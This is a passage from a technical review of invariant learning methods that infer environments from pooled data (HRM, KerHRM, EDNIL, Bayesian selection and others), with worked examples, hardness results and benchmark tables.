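1. A clause of three conditions can be satisfied in seven ways. Create one feature for each way, plus one extra feature for the whole formula. A formula with k clauses gives 7k + 1 features, or 64 for nine clauses.
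2. In the first environment, make all the features uncorrelated and give each a coefficient of 1.
3. In the second environment, add a correlation between any two features that represent contradictory choices, such as one that makes a variable true and another that makes it false.
4. Set the covariances with the label so that the coefficients match those of the first environment only for a set that contains the extra feature and one feature per clause, with no contradictions.

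Each invariant set then corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. Ordinary regression on these data is easy, so the difficulty comes from comparing the environments. The problem remains hard, in a slightly weaker technical sense, when the data identify the invariant set uniquely. Approximation is also hard, because a polynomial-time method that always came close enough to an invariant predictor would solve 3-SAT.

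Zhou and colleagues rely on their sparse-recovery assumption, and Gu and colleagues rely on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Neither barrier depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Both results describe worst cases, and many datasets are easier. In the example with b equal to 1 and −1, the correlation of x₁ with the label is 0.71 in both environments, while that of x₂ changes from 0.82 to −0.82, so checking the features one at a time is enough. Gu and colleagues turn such checks into a practical estimator that penalizes each feature in proportion to how much its predictive contribution varies between environments, whereas HRM applies the same penalty α to every feature. In this example, x₁ would have no penalty. If the invariant features are uncorrelated with one another, one-at-a-time checks identify the right set. Otherwise the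 method has to check larger groups, which takes more computation. A small penalty gives a predictor close to ordinary regression and a large one gives the invariant predictor, so the user can keep some of the predictive value of unstable features.

Coefficients can also be stable by coincidence. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the label affects a feature with strength ½ in one environment and 2 in the other, yet the regression coefficient for predicting the label from that feature is 0.4 in both. Predictions from this feature and from the true cause have the same average squared error, 0.5. The gradient-variance penalty is zero for either feature on its own, so HRM's objective scores them equally.

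### Bayesian selection

HRM returns a single mask, with no indication of how well the data support it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead compute a probability for every mask. Their method, Bayesian Invariant Prediction (BIP), fits two kinds of model for each mask: one for the label in all environments together, and a separate one for each environment. The posterior probability of mask M is proportional to

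p(M) · Π over all examples of g(y | M ⊙ x) / pₑ(y | M ⊙ x)

where p(M) is the prior probability, g is the shared model and pₑ is the model for the example's own environment. If the mask is invariant, the two models agree and each ratio is close to 1. Otherwise the shared model fits worse, and the product shrinks with every example.

With linear Gaussian models and b equal to 1 and −1, keeping both inputs lowers the log of the product by an average of ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 per example, and keeping only x₂ lowers it by ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55. After 100 examples, the product for keeping both inputs is around 10⁻¹⁵. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of wrong masks falls exponentially with the amount of data, at a rate set by the wrong mask that is hardest to tell from an invariant one. The probability falls faster when the environments are more varied.

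The formula does not reward accurate prediction. In the same example, the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty mask is also invariant, and only the prior distinguishes it from the correct mask. The convergence proof assumes that only one mask is invariant, which excludes this case. If x₁ varied more in one environment than in the other, the label would too, and the data would rule out the empty mask.

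Computing every probability takes 2ᵈ model comparisons. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues approximate the posterior by giving each feature its own independent probability of being in the mask. They train these probabilities with hard masks instead of soft gates, using a gradient estimator designed for discrete variables. On gene data with 6,169 features, this version predicted better than competing methods, most of which first had to reduce the data to ten features. However, independent probabilities cannot represent a conclusion such as "either of these two features, but not both", and the approximation is not guaranteed to find the best mask.

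*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (BEIR; Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models the spurious features as well. Each feature either helps to predict the label, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or is predicted from the label, with a separate coefficient for each environment. The posterior gives the probability of each explanation. A feature unrelated to the label fits neither, and BEIR may keep it, so an extended version then runs an ordinary feature-selection method to remove such features. HRM's penalty α has the same purpose.

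One simulation separates the effect of environment diversity from that of sample size. Recovery of the correct features improved more with three environments of 25 examples each, one with all the spurious relations reversed, than with two identical environments of 50 examples each. In a comparison with ten features, BEIR recovered the exact set most often and BIP came second. However, the simulated spurious features were linear effects of the label, as BEIR's model assumes.

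BIP and BEIR both treat the environment labels as certain. If the labels came from a clustering step, their probabilities would not account for uncertainty about how the data were divided, and so would overstate how well the data support the selected features.

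## Alternating between environment inference and invariant prediction

HRM's selection module requires data divided into environments, and its clustering module works best on the features that the selection module has rejected. Each module therefore depends on the other's output, which Liu and colleagues call a circular dependency. They run the first clustering on all features and then alternate between the modules. They expect each module to improve the other, since better environments expose more spurious features, and a cleaner set of spurious features gives better environments.

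### The HRM loop

1. Set Ψ(X) = X, so that the clustering starts with every input.
2. Cluster the examples by how Ψ(X) predicts the label, and assign each example to one of K environments.
3. Fit the feature mask M and the predictor on these environments.
4. Set Ψ(X) = (1 − M) ⊙ X and return to step 2.

Step 4 relies on each input being either invariant or spurious, so HRM breaks down on images, as Liu, Hu and colleagues note in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021).

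The released code departs from the paper in two ways. It puts each example in the environment whose model predicts it best, whereas the paper draws the environment at random. It also keeps every input in the clustering regression, but penalises an input's coefficient more heavily the more likely its gate is to be open. This prevents the regression from undoing a soft gate by using a larger weight. The simulation script runs the loop for five rounds and restarts both modules from scratch in each.

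### Two rounds on a small example

Let x₁ have variance 1, let y = x₁ + noise with variance 1/9, and let x₂ = b·y + noise with variance 1. Half the data come from a source with b = 1 and half from a source with b = −1.

In round 1, the clustering uses both inputs. The best prediction of y is 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ in the first source and 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ in the second. These rules are hard to tell apart because x₁ predicts y well. Even if the clustering finds both rules exactly and assigns each example to the rule whose prediction is closer to y, it puts 36% of the examples in the wrong part. The slope of y on x₂ is then about 0.4 in one part and −0.4 in the other, while the slope on x₁ is 1 in both, so the selection module keeps x₁ and passes x₂ back to the clustering.

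In round 2, the clustering uses only x₂, and the two rules become 0.53x₂ and −0.53x₂. These are much further apart relative to the noise, so the share of misplaced examples falls to 24%. The slopes on x₂ in the two parts are about 0.6 and −0.6, which overshoot the true values because matching each example to the closer rule exaggerates the difference. The gradient variance for a mask that keeps only x₂ rises from 2.7 to 6.2.

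In this balanced mixture, x₂ doesn't improve prediction on average, so the selection module already finds the right mask in the first round. When most of the data come from one source, x₂ helps on average, and whether the module drops it may depend on the larger penalty in the second round.

### How the loop can settle on the wrong features

The noisy version of the cats and dogs example shows how alternation can fail. If we merge the two recorded collections in equal amounts, the animal agrees with the label for 75% of the pictures, the background for 90%, and the signature for 50%, so the signature is uninformative. We code every feature and the label as +1 or −1 and use linear models without a constant term.

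With all three inputs, exactly three divisions into two clusters fit the data perfectly. Each sorts the pictures by whether a particular feature agrees with the label. One cluster's model predicts the label the feature indicates, and the other's predicts the opposite. The table shows how each division goes through the loop, assuming a narrow Gaussian and a small penalty α on the number of features. The clustering loss omits a constant shared by all three.

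| First division: does this feature agree with the label? | Clustering loss | Features kept | Features passed back | Best-fitting second division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.33 | animal | background, signature | background |
| Animal | 0.56 | background | animal, signature | animal |
| Signature | 0.69 | animal, background | signature | signature |

Only the first row leads to the right mask. In the second row, the selection module wrongly keeps the background. The next clustering then runs without the background, and its best fit again divides the pictures by the animal. In the third row, the background is stable across the two parts, so it stays in the predictor and never reaches the clustering step, the only step that could expose it. The resulting predictor follows the background whenever animal and background disagree, so it is always wrong in sources where the background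 is reversed.

The prediction error on the training data does not reveal the mistake, because the correct mask has a higher average squared error (0.75) than the masks in the second row (0.36) and the third row (0.32).

The clustering loss favours the correct division here, but only because 90% to 10% is the most uneven of the three splits, and uneven splits have a higher likelihood when they fit equally well. If the animal agreed with the label 95% of the time, dividing by the animal would have a loss of 0.20, and the loop would tend to discard the animal. EIIL fails under the same condition.

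A later round can also undo the result of a good earlier round. Suppose the first round divides the pictures by background and keeps only the animal in the predictor. The second clustering restarts with background and signature and could stop at a division by signature, which also fits perfectly. The selection module would then put the background back into the predictor.

### What Theorem 4.3 proves

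Theorem 4.3 of Liu and colleagues has two parts, each of which takes the output of one module as already correct.

- If the environments have the same invariance set as all possible environments, the selection module learns the maximal invariant predictor.
- If the selection module has found that predictor, and the pooled data include every possible environment, some division of the data minimises the clustering objective and has the correct invariance set.

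In the authors' reading, each module is optimal if the other is, so a global optimum exists. The theorem does not say that the loop reaches this optimum from its starting point, where neither module has the right answer. It would take a different kind of result to show that a slightly better division always leads to a better mask, and that a better mask leads to a better division. Nor does the theorem rule out wrong divisions and masks that support each other, as in the last two rows of the table. (The noisy cats and dogs fall outside its assumptions anyway, because the background there follows the noise in the label.)

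The second part guarantees only that at least one minimiser of the clustering objective is correct, and the objective can have other minimisers. The proof shows that dividing the data by true source attains the minimum. A restatement in the appendix claims more, that the environments the algorithm learns have the correct invariance set, which does not follow from this proof. The condition on the data is also demanding, since OOD generalisation is meant to handle environments that are missing from the training data.

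Many alternating algorithms guarantee that their objective never gets worse. In EM, for example, neither step can lower the likelihood. HRM lacks this guarantee because its two modules minimise different objectives, and a step that lowers one can raise the other.

In the notes published with the code, Liu repeats that the clustering may not converge, and adds that the next round sometimes brings no improvement or even makes the results worse. Good settings also differ between tasks. The weight of the invariance penalty ranges from 0.1 to 1,000 and may need careful tuning. On some tasks, Liu drops features whose selection probability is below a threshold (0.20 in the simulations). On others, where the probabilities are close together, Liu uses them as continuous weights instead.

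### Simulations with selection bias

The first simulation of Liu and colleagues creates a spurious correlation by choosing which points enter the data. The label is y = f(Φ) + noise, where f is a linear function of the invariant inputs plus the product of three of them. A spurious input v starts out independent of everything else. The simulation then keeps each point with probability

|r|^(−5·|f(Φ) − sign(r)·v|)

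With r = 1.9, a point always stays in the data if v equals f(Φ), stays 20% of the time if they differ by 0.5, and stays 4% of the time if they differ by 1. In the data that remain, v closely tracks the label. A negative r makes v track −f(Φ) instead, and values of r closer to 1 or −1 give a weaker correlation.

All the methods fit linear models, which cannot represent the product term. Including v can improve their fit because it carries information about the product that a linear function of the invariant inputs misses. A model that could represent f exactly would gain nothing from v.

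In the main setting, the training set has 2,000 points with ten inputs each, one of which is spurious in this way. An environment with r = 1.9 supplies 95% of the points, and one with r = −1.1 supplies the other 5%. In the ten test environments, r is between −3 and 3. The table shows the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the error across these test environments, each averaged over ten runs.

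| Method | Mean error | Spread | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.102 | 0.613 |
| IRM with true environment labels | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.577 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

One round achieved about a third of HRM's improvement over ERM, in both the mean and the spread, and later rounds achieved the rest. The full loop also beat a single round in the four other settings where Liu and colleagues compared them, with weaker or stronger selection or with 20 or 40 inputs. These comparisons are the best evidence that the feedback helps.

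HRM was less stable with more spurious inputs. When five of the ten inputs were spurious, its spread rose to 0.057, close to the 0.061 of IRM with true labels and about half of ERM's 0.112.

### Simulations where the label influences an input

In the second simulation, the label y causes the spurious inputs, each of which is a multiple of y plus noise. The standard deviation of this noise is between 0.2 and 1.0 in the three training environments and between 3 and 15 in the seven test environments. A spurious input therefore predicts the label very well in some of the training data but is nearly useless in the noisiest test environment.

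The first test has nine invariant inputs and one spurious input, and the second has five of each. The table gives the error in the first training environment and in the furthest test environment.

| Method | First test: training | First test: furthest | Second test: training | Second test: furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.689 | 0.238 | 0.980 |
| IRM with true environment labels | 0.306 | 0.392 | 0.287 | 0.504 |
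| HRM, one round | 1.060 | 1.430 | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.335 |

The full loop has almost the same error in every environment. A single round is much less consistent. It does better than ERM in the furthest environment of the second test but far worse in the first test, where its error is high even on the training data. A model that relied on the spurious input would do well on the training data, so the first round probably dropped invariant inputs. If so, the later rounds corrected the first round's mistake, which they could not do in the cats and dogs example. Liu and colleagues do not examine what changed between rounds.

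### Insurance, income and house prices

Liu and colleagues also tested HRM on three real datasets.

- **Car insurance.** The task is to predict whether a person will buy insurance. The researchers selected the data so that the outcome was correlated with sex, and reversed the correlation in the test data. They repeated this with five strengths of correlation.
- **Income.** This is the same census task as in the EIIL and EDNIL experiments, with ten environments defined by sex and race. The training data consist of 693 people from one environment and 200 from another, and the tests cover all ten.
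- **House prices.** The task is to predict sale prices in King County in the United States from 17 variables. The researchers divided the houses into six periods by the year of construction, trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920, and tested on the later periods.

HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments, and it often beat IRM with environment labels. The insurance shift is artificial and exactly the kind that invariant learning should handle, while the income and house-price shifts come from real differences between groups and periods. But for house prices, the labels given to IRM only separated the 1900s from the 1910s, which may be little help in identifying which relations change later in the century. Beating IRM in that test is therefore weak evidence that HRM's environments are good in general.

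The real-data comparison leaves out the one-round version, so it cannot show whether the loop caused HRM's results. Later classification tests by Lin and colleagues, who developed ZIN, were much less favourable to HRM.

### Does feedback help other methods?

Creager and colleagues, however, found no benefit from alternating updates in EIIL. They also note that alternation raises a conceptual problem, because the final model should be invariant across all the environments found during training. In a simple loop, each new division of the data replaces the last, so the model can again come to rely on a spurious feature that an earlier division exposed. Keeping every past division would prevent this, but one bad division could then permanently rule out an invariant feature.

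The two results do not directly conflict, because HRM and EIIL would pass different information back to the environment inference step. Once EIIL's model relied on shape instead of colour, the next search for environments would make shape look unstable, and the next model would return to colour. HRM instead passes back the features that its model has rejected.

EDNIL, the method of Huang and colleagues, provides independent evidence in favour of feedback. It also alternates between inferring environments and training an invariant model, but it uses the invariant model as a check on the division. While updating the environments, it freezes the invariant predictor and adds a penalty equal to the variance of that predictor's average loss across environments:

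Varₑ( E[ℓ(Φ(X), Y) | e] )

A predictor that already relies on the animal has a low loss on pictures where the animal agrees with the label and a high loss on the rest, so the penalty discourages dividing the pictures that way. When Huang and colleagues removed this penalty, worst-case accuracy on the resampled census data fell from 77.5% to 72.5% on average, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.3 to 3.3 points. This penalty had a much smaller effect than EDNIL's penalty on dependence between environment and label.

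### Inferring environments for dynamical systems

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies alternation to data that change over time. Each example is a trajectory, a series of states such as the sizes of predator and prey populations. All trajectories follow the same kind of equation, but its parameters depend on the environment, and nobody has recorded which environment each trajectory came from.

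The aim differs from that of HRM. An invariant learner discards whatever changes between environments, whereas this method, DynaInfer, keeps it in a separate part of the model. It models the rate of change of the state x as

dx/dt = h(x; θ, φₑ)

where the parameters θ are common to all environments and φₑ belongs to environment e. A penalty on the size of φₑ pushes as much as possible into the shared part. Starting from random networks, DynaInfer repeats two steps:

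1. Assign each trajectory to the environment whose model currently predicts it with the smallest error.
2. Refit θ and all the φₑ to the new assignment.

Neither step raises the objective, which is the total prediction error plus the penalty, so the loss never rises from one round to the next (Liu, He and colleagues, Proposition 3.1). Under an extra condition that limits the number of possible best fits, every drop in the loss is at least some fixed constant, so the loss stops falling after finitely many rounds. HRM has no comparable guarantee. However, the proposition assumes that step 2 finds the exact optimum, which neural network training does not ensure, and the loop can still stop at a poor assignment.

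The problem is also easier than HRM's because each trajectory contains many observations from the same environment. The main experiments use simulated trajectories. On the predator–prey system, the correct model's error for a training trajectory was typically thousands of times smaller than any other model's.

Liu, He and colleagues tested three systems: predator and prey populations with nine environments, a chemical reaction with three, and fluid flow with four. The table shows the squared prediction error on new trajectories from the training environments, in units of 10⁻⁵. The underlying model is LEADS, an existing method that normally needs environment labels.

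| Assignment of trajectories | Predator–prey | Chemical reaction | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | 7,410 | 960 | 6,710 |
| Random | 7,380 | 936 | 6,580 |
| Each in its own environment | 49 | 165 | 4,110 |
| DynaInfer | 7.9 | 4.1 | 705 |
| True environments | 7.0 | 13.4 | 655 |

DynaInfer performs close to how well the model does with the true environment labels on two systems and better on the third, though results with the true labels varied a lot between runs on that system. It was less reliable with CoDA, another underlying model. In one version of CoDA, the predator–prey error was about six times as high as with the true labels, and its standard deviation across runs was larger than its mean, probably because some runs ended in a bad environment assignment.

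Assuming too few environments increases the error more than assuming too many. On the predator–prey system, assuming eight environments instead of the true nine made the error 15 times as large. Assuming more than nine usually raised the error by a factor of less than five, and most of the extra environments stayed empty.

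## Alternation when the features must be learned

HRM's feature mask cannot separate shape from colour in Colored MNIST. A fixed mask also cannot keep the birds and drop the backgrounds in photographs, because the same pixel may show a bird's wing in one picture and water in the next. A neural network can learn features that separate the two, but once it has learned to ignore the background, its features no longer contain the background information that the clustering step needs.

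*Integrated Latent Heterogeneity and Invariance Learning in Kernel Space* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the KerHRM paper, avoids this problem by running the loop on a large, fixed set of features computed from the network before training.

### Turning a network into a linear model

Let w₀ be the network's initial weights and w its weights after training. If training changes the weights only slightly, then

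f_w(x) ≈ f_w₀(x) + ∇f_w₀(x) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f_w₀(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its entries are the neural tangent features of x, one per weight. They can be complicated functions of x, but they stay fixed during training, and the approximate output is linear in w. Fitting the network becomes a linear regression on these features.

For example, take a network with two weights, f(x) = v · max(0, ux), with u = 2 and v = 3. At x = 1 the output is 6, and the tangent features are 3 (for u) and 2 (for v). If both weights rise by 0.1, the linear formula gives 6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 6.5, while the true output is 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further, so it works best for very wide networks, where each weight has to move only a little.

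A realistic network has too many tangent features to cluster on directly. A network with 500 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,024 units has more than half a million per example. KerHRM therefore compresses them with a singular value decomposition, which finds the k directions along which the gradients vary most. If the columns of V are these directions, each example has k compressed features z(x) = Vᵀ∇f_w₀(x), and the coefficients of the linear model are θ = Vᵀ(w − w₀). The compression does not use the labels, so it can discard an invariant feature that accounts for little of the variation.

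### The KerHRM loop

1. Cluster the examples by how the features Ψ(x) predict the label, with one linear model per cluster. In the first round, Ψ(x) = z(x).
2. Treat the clusters as environments and learn an invariant direction θ_inv, the coefficients of a linear predictor that works in all of them.
3. Train the actual network so that its weights move in the direction given by θ_inv.
4. Remove the invariant direction from the features and return to step 1.

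Step 4 replaces HRM's complementary mask with a projection:

Ψ(x) = z(x) − ( ⟨z(x), θ_inv⟩ / ‖θ_inv‖² ) · θ_inv

The inner product ⟨z(x), θ_inv⟩ is the invariant model's prediction, apart from the network's initial output. After the subtraction, Ψ(x) is orthogonal to θ_inv, so a linear model with coefficients θ_inv can no longer recover that prediction.

A mixture of two Gaussian components shows the effect. Take the Gaussian data from the two-round HRM example, where x₁ is invariant and x₂ follows the label with b = 1 in one source and b = −1 in the other. This time, the dataset records only

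z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

No mask can isolate x₁, but the invariant predictor is still linear, with θ_inv = (1/√2, 1/√2) and ⟨z, θ_inv⟩ = x₁. The projection leaves (x₂/√2, −x₂/√2), which depends only on x₂. For example, if x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the projection turns (2.83, 1.41) into (0.71, −0.71). The second clustering therefore uses the same information as in the unmixed version and improves by the same amount.

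This result depends on how the inputs are mixed, because removing a direction does not always remove all the information about a feature. If the dataset records x₁ + x₂ and x₂ instead, the invariant direction is (1, −1), and removing it leaves both features equal to x₂ + x₁/2. They still depend on x₁, so the next clustering can partly divide the data by the invariant feature.

### KerHRM's results

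In the classification simulation, Liu, Hu and colleagues mixed the invariant and spurious parts before giving them to the models. The table shows test accuracy at r₂ = 0.80, where r₂ controls the strength of the spurious correlation in the second training environment.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4% |
| IRM with environment labels | 40.1% |
| HRM | 48.8% |
| KerHRM, one round | 61.9% |
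| KerHRM, full loop | 69.3% |

ERM does much worse than guessing, as expected when the spurious correlation is reversed at test time. A single round of KerHRM beats HRM's full loop by 13 points, and further rounds add another 7, so replacing the mask matters more here than repeating the loop.

On the Colored MNIST variant with 20% label noise and a ceiling of 80%, KerHRM reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for EIIL and 28.2% for HRM. But HRM did better than KerHRM in the regression simulation with unmixed inputs and r = 1.5, where HRM's assumption holds.

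The simulated regression data suit the projection well because the mixing matrix is random but orthogonal, like the one in the first Gaussian example, according to Huang and colleagues, who reused this design. Real images may not have this orthogonal structure.

Huang and colleagues also found that KerHRM's results depended heavily on the random seed. On their version of Colored MNIST, accuracy with the colour correlation reversed averaged 58.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The five best runs averaged 66.1%, but a user without suitable test data could not identify them. On the census data, accuracy averaged 67.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. In some runs accuracy hardly improved from round to round, a problem that Liu, Hu and colleagues had also observed.

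The other obstacle is the memory needed to store the gradients. For a network with half a million weights, the uncompressed gradients of 5,000 images take up about 10 gigabytes, and this grows in proportion to the number of images. Huang and colleagues followed the recommended settings and trained KerHRM on 5,000 of the 50,000 digits, and they left it out of their tests with large pretrained networks.

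### EDNIL: one network with several heads

EDNIL keeps the idea of one predictive model per environment but learns the features as well. Its inference network has a shared encoder Ψ and K small output layers, or heads, f¹ to fᴷ. Each head plays the part of a cluster centre. The probability that an example belongs to environment e depends on how well that head predicts its label:

P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓ(fᵉ(Ψ(x)), y)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−ℓ(fʲ(Ψ(x)), y)/τ)

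A lower temperature τ makes the assignment sharper. Suppose two heads give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label of an example. With cross-entropy and τ = 0.5, the example belongs to the first environment with probability 0.76. With τ = 0.1, the probability is above 0.99.

Training minimises L_ED + βL_LI + γL_IP, where β and γ are weights.

The environment diversification loss, L_ED, sums the negative log of each example's highest environment probability, with extra weight for small environments. It is small when one head predicts an example much better than the others. If two heads give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the example contributes 0.58 at τ = 0.5. If the second head gives only 0.1, the example contributes 0.01. Training therefore pushes the other heads to get the example wrong, whereas HRM's clustering only fits each model to its own examples.

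**Label independence.** L_LI is the same label-entropy term that the predictive heterogeneity method uses for classification. The term is especially important for EDNIL because EDNIL combines hard assignment with an assignment formula like HRM's, and that combination split the pictures from two photo sources exactly by label.

**Invariance preservation.** L_IP is the penalty on differences in the frozen invariant predictor's loss between environments, through which the invariant model influences the division.

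EDNIL trains the invariant model, a separate network, with IRM on the inferred environments. It gives less weight to environments with uncertain assignments, because the early divisions are often poor. It updates the two networks alternately and uses only the invariant one for prediction after training.

EDNIL's design assumes a causal graph in which the invariant features cause the label, the label influences the spurious features, and the environment influences only the spurious features. Colored MNIST fits this graph, but two hospitals with different proportions of sick patients do not, because there the environment is related to the label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow the graph and that their method needs a stronger guarantee.

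### How EDNIL compares with KerHRM

KerHRM removes the part of the features it estimates to be invariant before it clusters again. EDNIL skips this step and relies on the invariance penalty instead, so it can update its features throughout training, work with small batches and start from a pretrained network. On a single graphics card, a run took 2 minutes on Colored MNIST and 40 minutes on Waterbirds.

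The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst test condition. Huang and colleagues used their knowledge of the spurious features to construct ideal environments for IRM.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | KerHRM | EDNIL | IRM, ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 40.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 21.7 | 63.1 | 58.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds | 72.8 | 68.6 | – | 78.6 | 83.2 |
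| SNLI | 52.6 | 51.7 | – | 54.5 | 56.9 |

On the first two datasets, where the researchers created the bias, EDNIL matches or comes close to the ideal environments. The gains on the other two are smaller. For Waterbirds, Huang and colleagues merged the original training and validation sets, so the models trained on far more examples of the rare combinations than usual, and ERM started from a higher level. EDNIL's 5.8-point lead over ERM also comes with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

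SNLI is the only one of the four datasets with a naturally occurring bias. The task is the same as in MultiNLI, and the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer. The worst condition is the 16% of the data on which a model given only the second sentence is confidently wrong. EDNIL gained 1.9 points over ERM on these examples, and even training with the ideal environments gained only 4.3.

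EDNIL depends less than EIIL on a suitably biased starting model, although it also begins with a short period of ERM training. On Waterbirds, EIIL's validation accuracy was 94.7% with a reference model trained for 100 steps and 95.8% with one trained for 500. Test performance differed considerably between the two, so validation accuracy was a poor guide for choosing the reference model. EDNIL's results were stable across starting models.

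Huang and colleagues also weakened the colour correlation in Colored MNIST until shape predicted the label better than colour did. EIIL failed in this setting, as it had in the original EIIL paper, while EDNIL's performance stayed closer to that of IRM with ideal environments. The invariance penalty may explain EDNIL's advantage, but it would protect colour just as well if the invariant model relied on colour, so it helps only after that model has learned something invariant.

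The number of heads mattered little as long as there were enough. On Colored MNIST, where two environments are ideal, Huang and colleagues found that extra heads became redundant. Each redundant head has a similar, moderate loss on every example, so it rarely has the lowest loss on any of them.

In a regression test with mixed inputs, EDNIL had the lowest squared error when a correlation was reversed, at 2.25, compared with 3.61 for KerHRM and 5.43 for ERM. But it had the highest error on data like the training set, at 1.97, compared with 1.25 for KerHRM and 0.77 for ERM.

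### Forecasting with inferred environments

*Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) describes FOIL, a forecasting method that also uses a network with several heads. FOIL freezes the forecasting model's current representation, fits one head per environment and assigns each time window to the head with the lowest error. It then trains the forecasting model with a penalty on differences in loss between these environments, and alternates between the two steps.

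HRM and KerHRM infer environments from the features they have removed, whereas FOIL infers them from the features that its representation still contains. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues expect no useful division into environments to be left once only invariant features remain. Label noise is a problem for this argument, because assigning each window to its best-fitting head can always lower the error by grouping windows according to their noise. To guard against this, FOIL gives each window the environment most common among its neighbours in time, assuming that real conditions, such as seasons, change slowly.

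Without the vote, FOIL did worse on all four datasets than a version with no environment inference. On flu data, the full method produced one environment of mostly winter data and another of mostly summer data, which makes sense for a seasonal disease.

FOIL's improvement of up to 85% is weak evidence that environment inference helps. Part of the improvement comes from a loss that rescales the forecast and the true values in each window to the same mean and spread before comparing them, which reduces the effect of unforeseen events such as policy changes. Removing this loss increased the error more than removing environment inference did. On exchange rates, the squared error of one forecasting model was 0.782 with ordinary training, 0.151 with the best existing method for changing distributions and 0.136 with FOIL. Across the four datasets, FOIL's error was about 10% lower than that of the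 best alternative.

### Graphs and learned transformations

A mask is possible again when the input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues introduce GIL, which trains a network to score every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the invariant subgraph. The network computes a new mask for each graph, so the invariant part can appear in a different place each time. GIL applies K-means to learned representations of the leftover subgraphs, treats the clusters as environments, and trains on them with HRM's gradient-variance penalty.

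K-means ignores the labels, which makes its environments less useful for identifying invariant features. In one of GIL's test datasets, each graph joins a motif that determines the label (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base that is only correlated with it (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). If the clustering works perfectly, each environment contains only one kind of base, so a base's relation to the label cannot be compared across environments. A predictor that learns a separate answer for each base can then have zero gradient variance. The average loss still favours the motif here because the motif determines the label exactly, but it might not if the labels were noisy. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) still uses K-means to find environments.

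*Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022) adds a different kind of feedback to EIIL. After each division, the method retrains the reference model on only the larger environment and then divides the data again. On Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label more often in the larger environment than in the full data, so the new reference model relies more on colour and gives a cleaner division. If the first division followed shape, however, repetition would strengthen that mistake too.

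*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (UAED; Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by transforming the training examples instead of dividing them, for instance by rotating images or changing the strength of a colour correlation. It alternates between updating the model and updating a probability distribution over these transformations. The transformations can produce combinations of features that are missing from the data, but someone has to supply ones that alter the spurious feature and leave the invariant one intact.

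UAED's general objective also has the weakness of rewarding easy environments. EIIL chooses environments that make the invariance penalty large, whereas UAED chooses its distribution to make the average loss and the robustness penalty small. Only a third term, which keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting one, counteracts this. The accompanying guarantee covers test environments whose distribution is close to the learned one. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 0.5, the guarantee allows the error rate to rise by 50 percentage points, which could reduce even a perfect classifier of two equally common classes to guessing.

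## Why pooled data alone cannot identify the invariant features

EIIL discards the invariant feature when its reference model relies on that feature, HRM's loop can settle on the wrong mask, and XRM does harm when the invariant feature is the easier one to learn. Lin and colleagues prove that inputs and labels alone, however many there are, do not determine which features are invariant, so no algorithm that uses only this data could avoid all such failures.

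### Two explanations of the same data

Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which correspond to shape and colour in Colored MNIST. The pooled data come in equal amounts from two environments. Shape matches the label in 75% of the examples and colour in 85%. Two different processes could have produced these data:

- **Shape is invariant.** The label follows shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. Colour then follows the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.
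- **Colour is invariant.** The label follows colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. Shape then follows the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

Within each environment, shape and colour match the label independently, so their probabilities multiply. If shape is invariant, both features match with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in one environment and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 in the other, an average of 0.6375. If colour is invariant, the probabilities are 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, and the average is again 0.6375. The averages for the two cases agree in every row of the table.

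| What matches the label | Shape invariant: each environment | Shape invariant: pooled | Colour invariant: each environment | Colour invariant: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600, 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680, 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape | 0.150, 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120, 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only colour | 0.200, 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170, 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050, 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030, 0.045 | 0.0375 |

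With environment labels, one can add the first two rows and check whether shape matches equally often in both environments. This check is impossible with only the pooled columns, and any algorithm trained on them learns the same thing whichever process generated the data.

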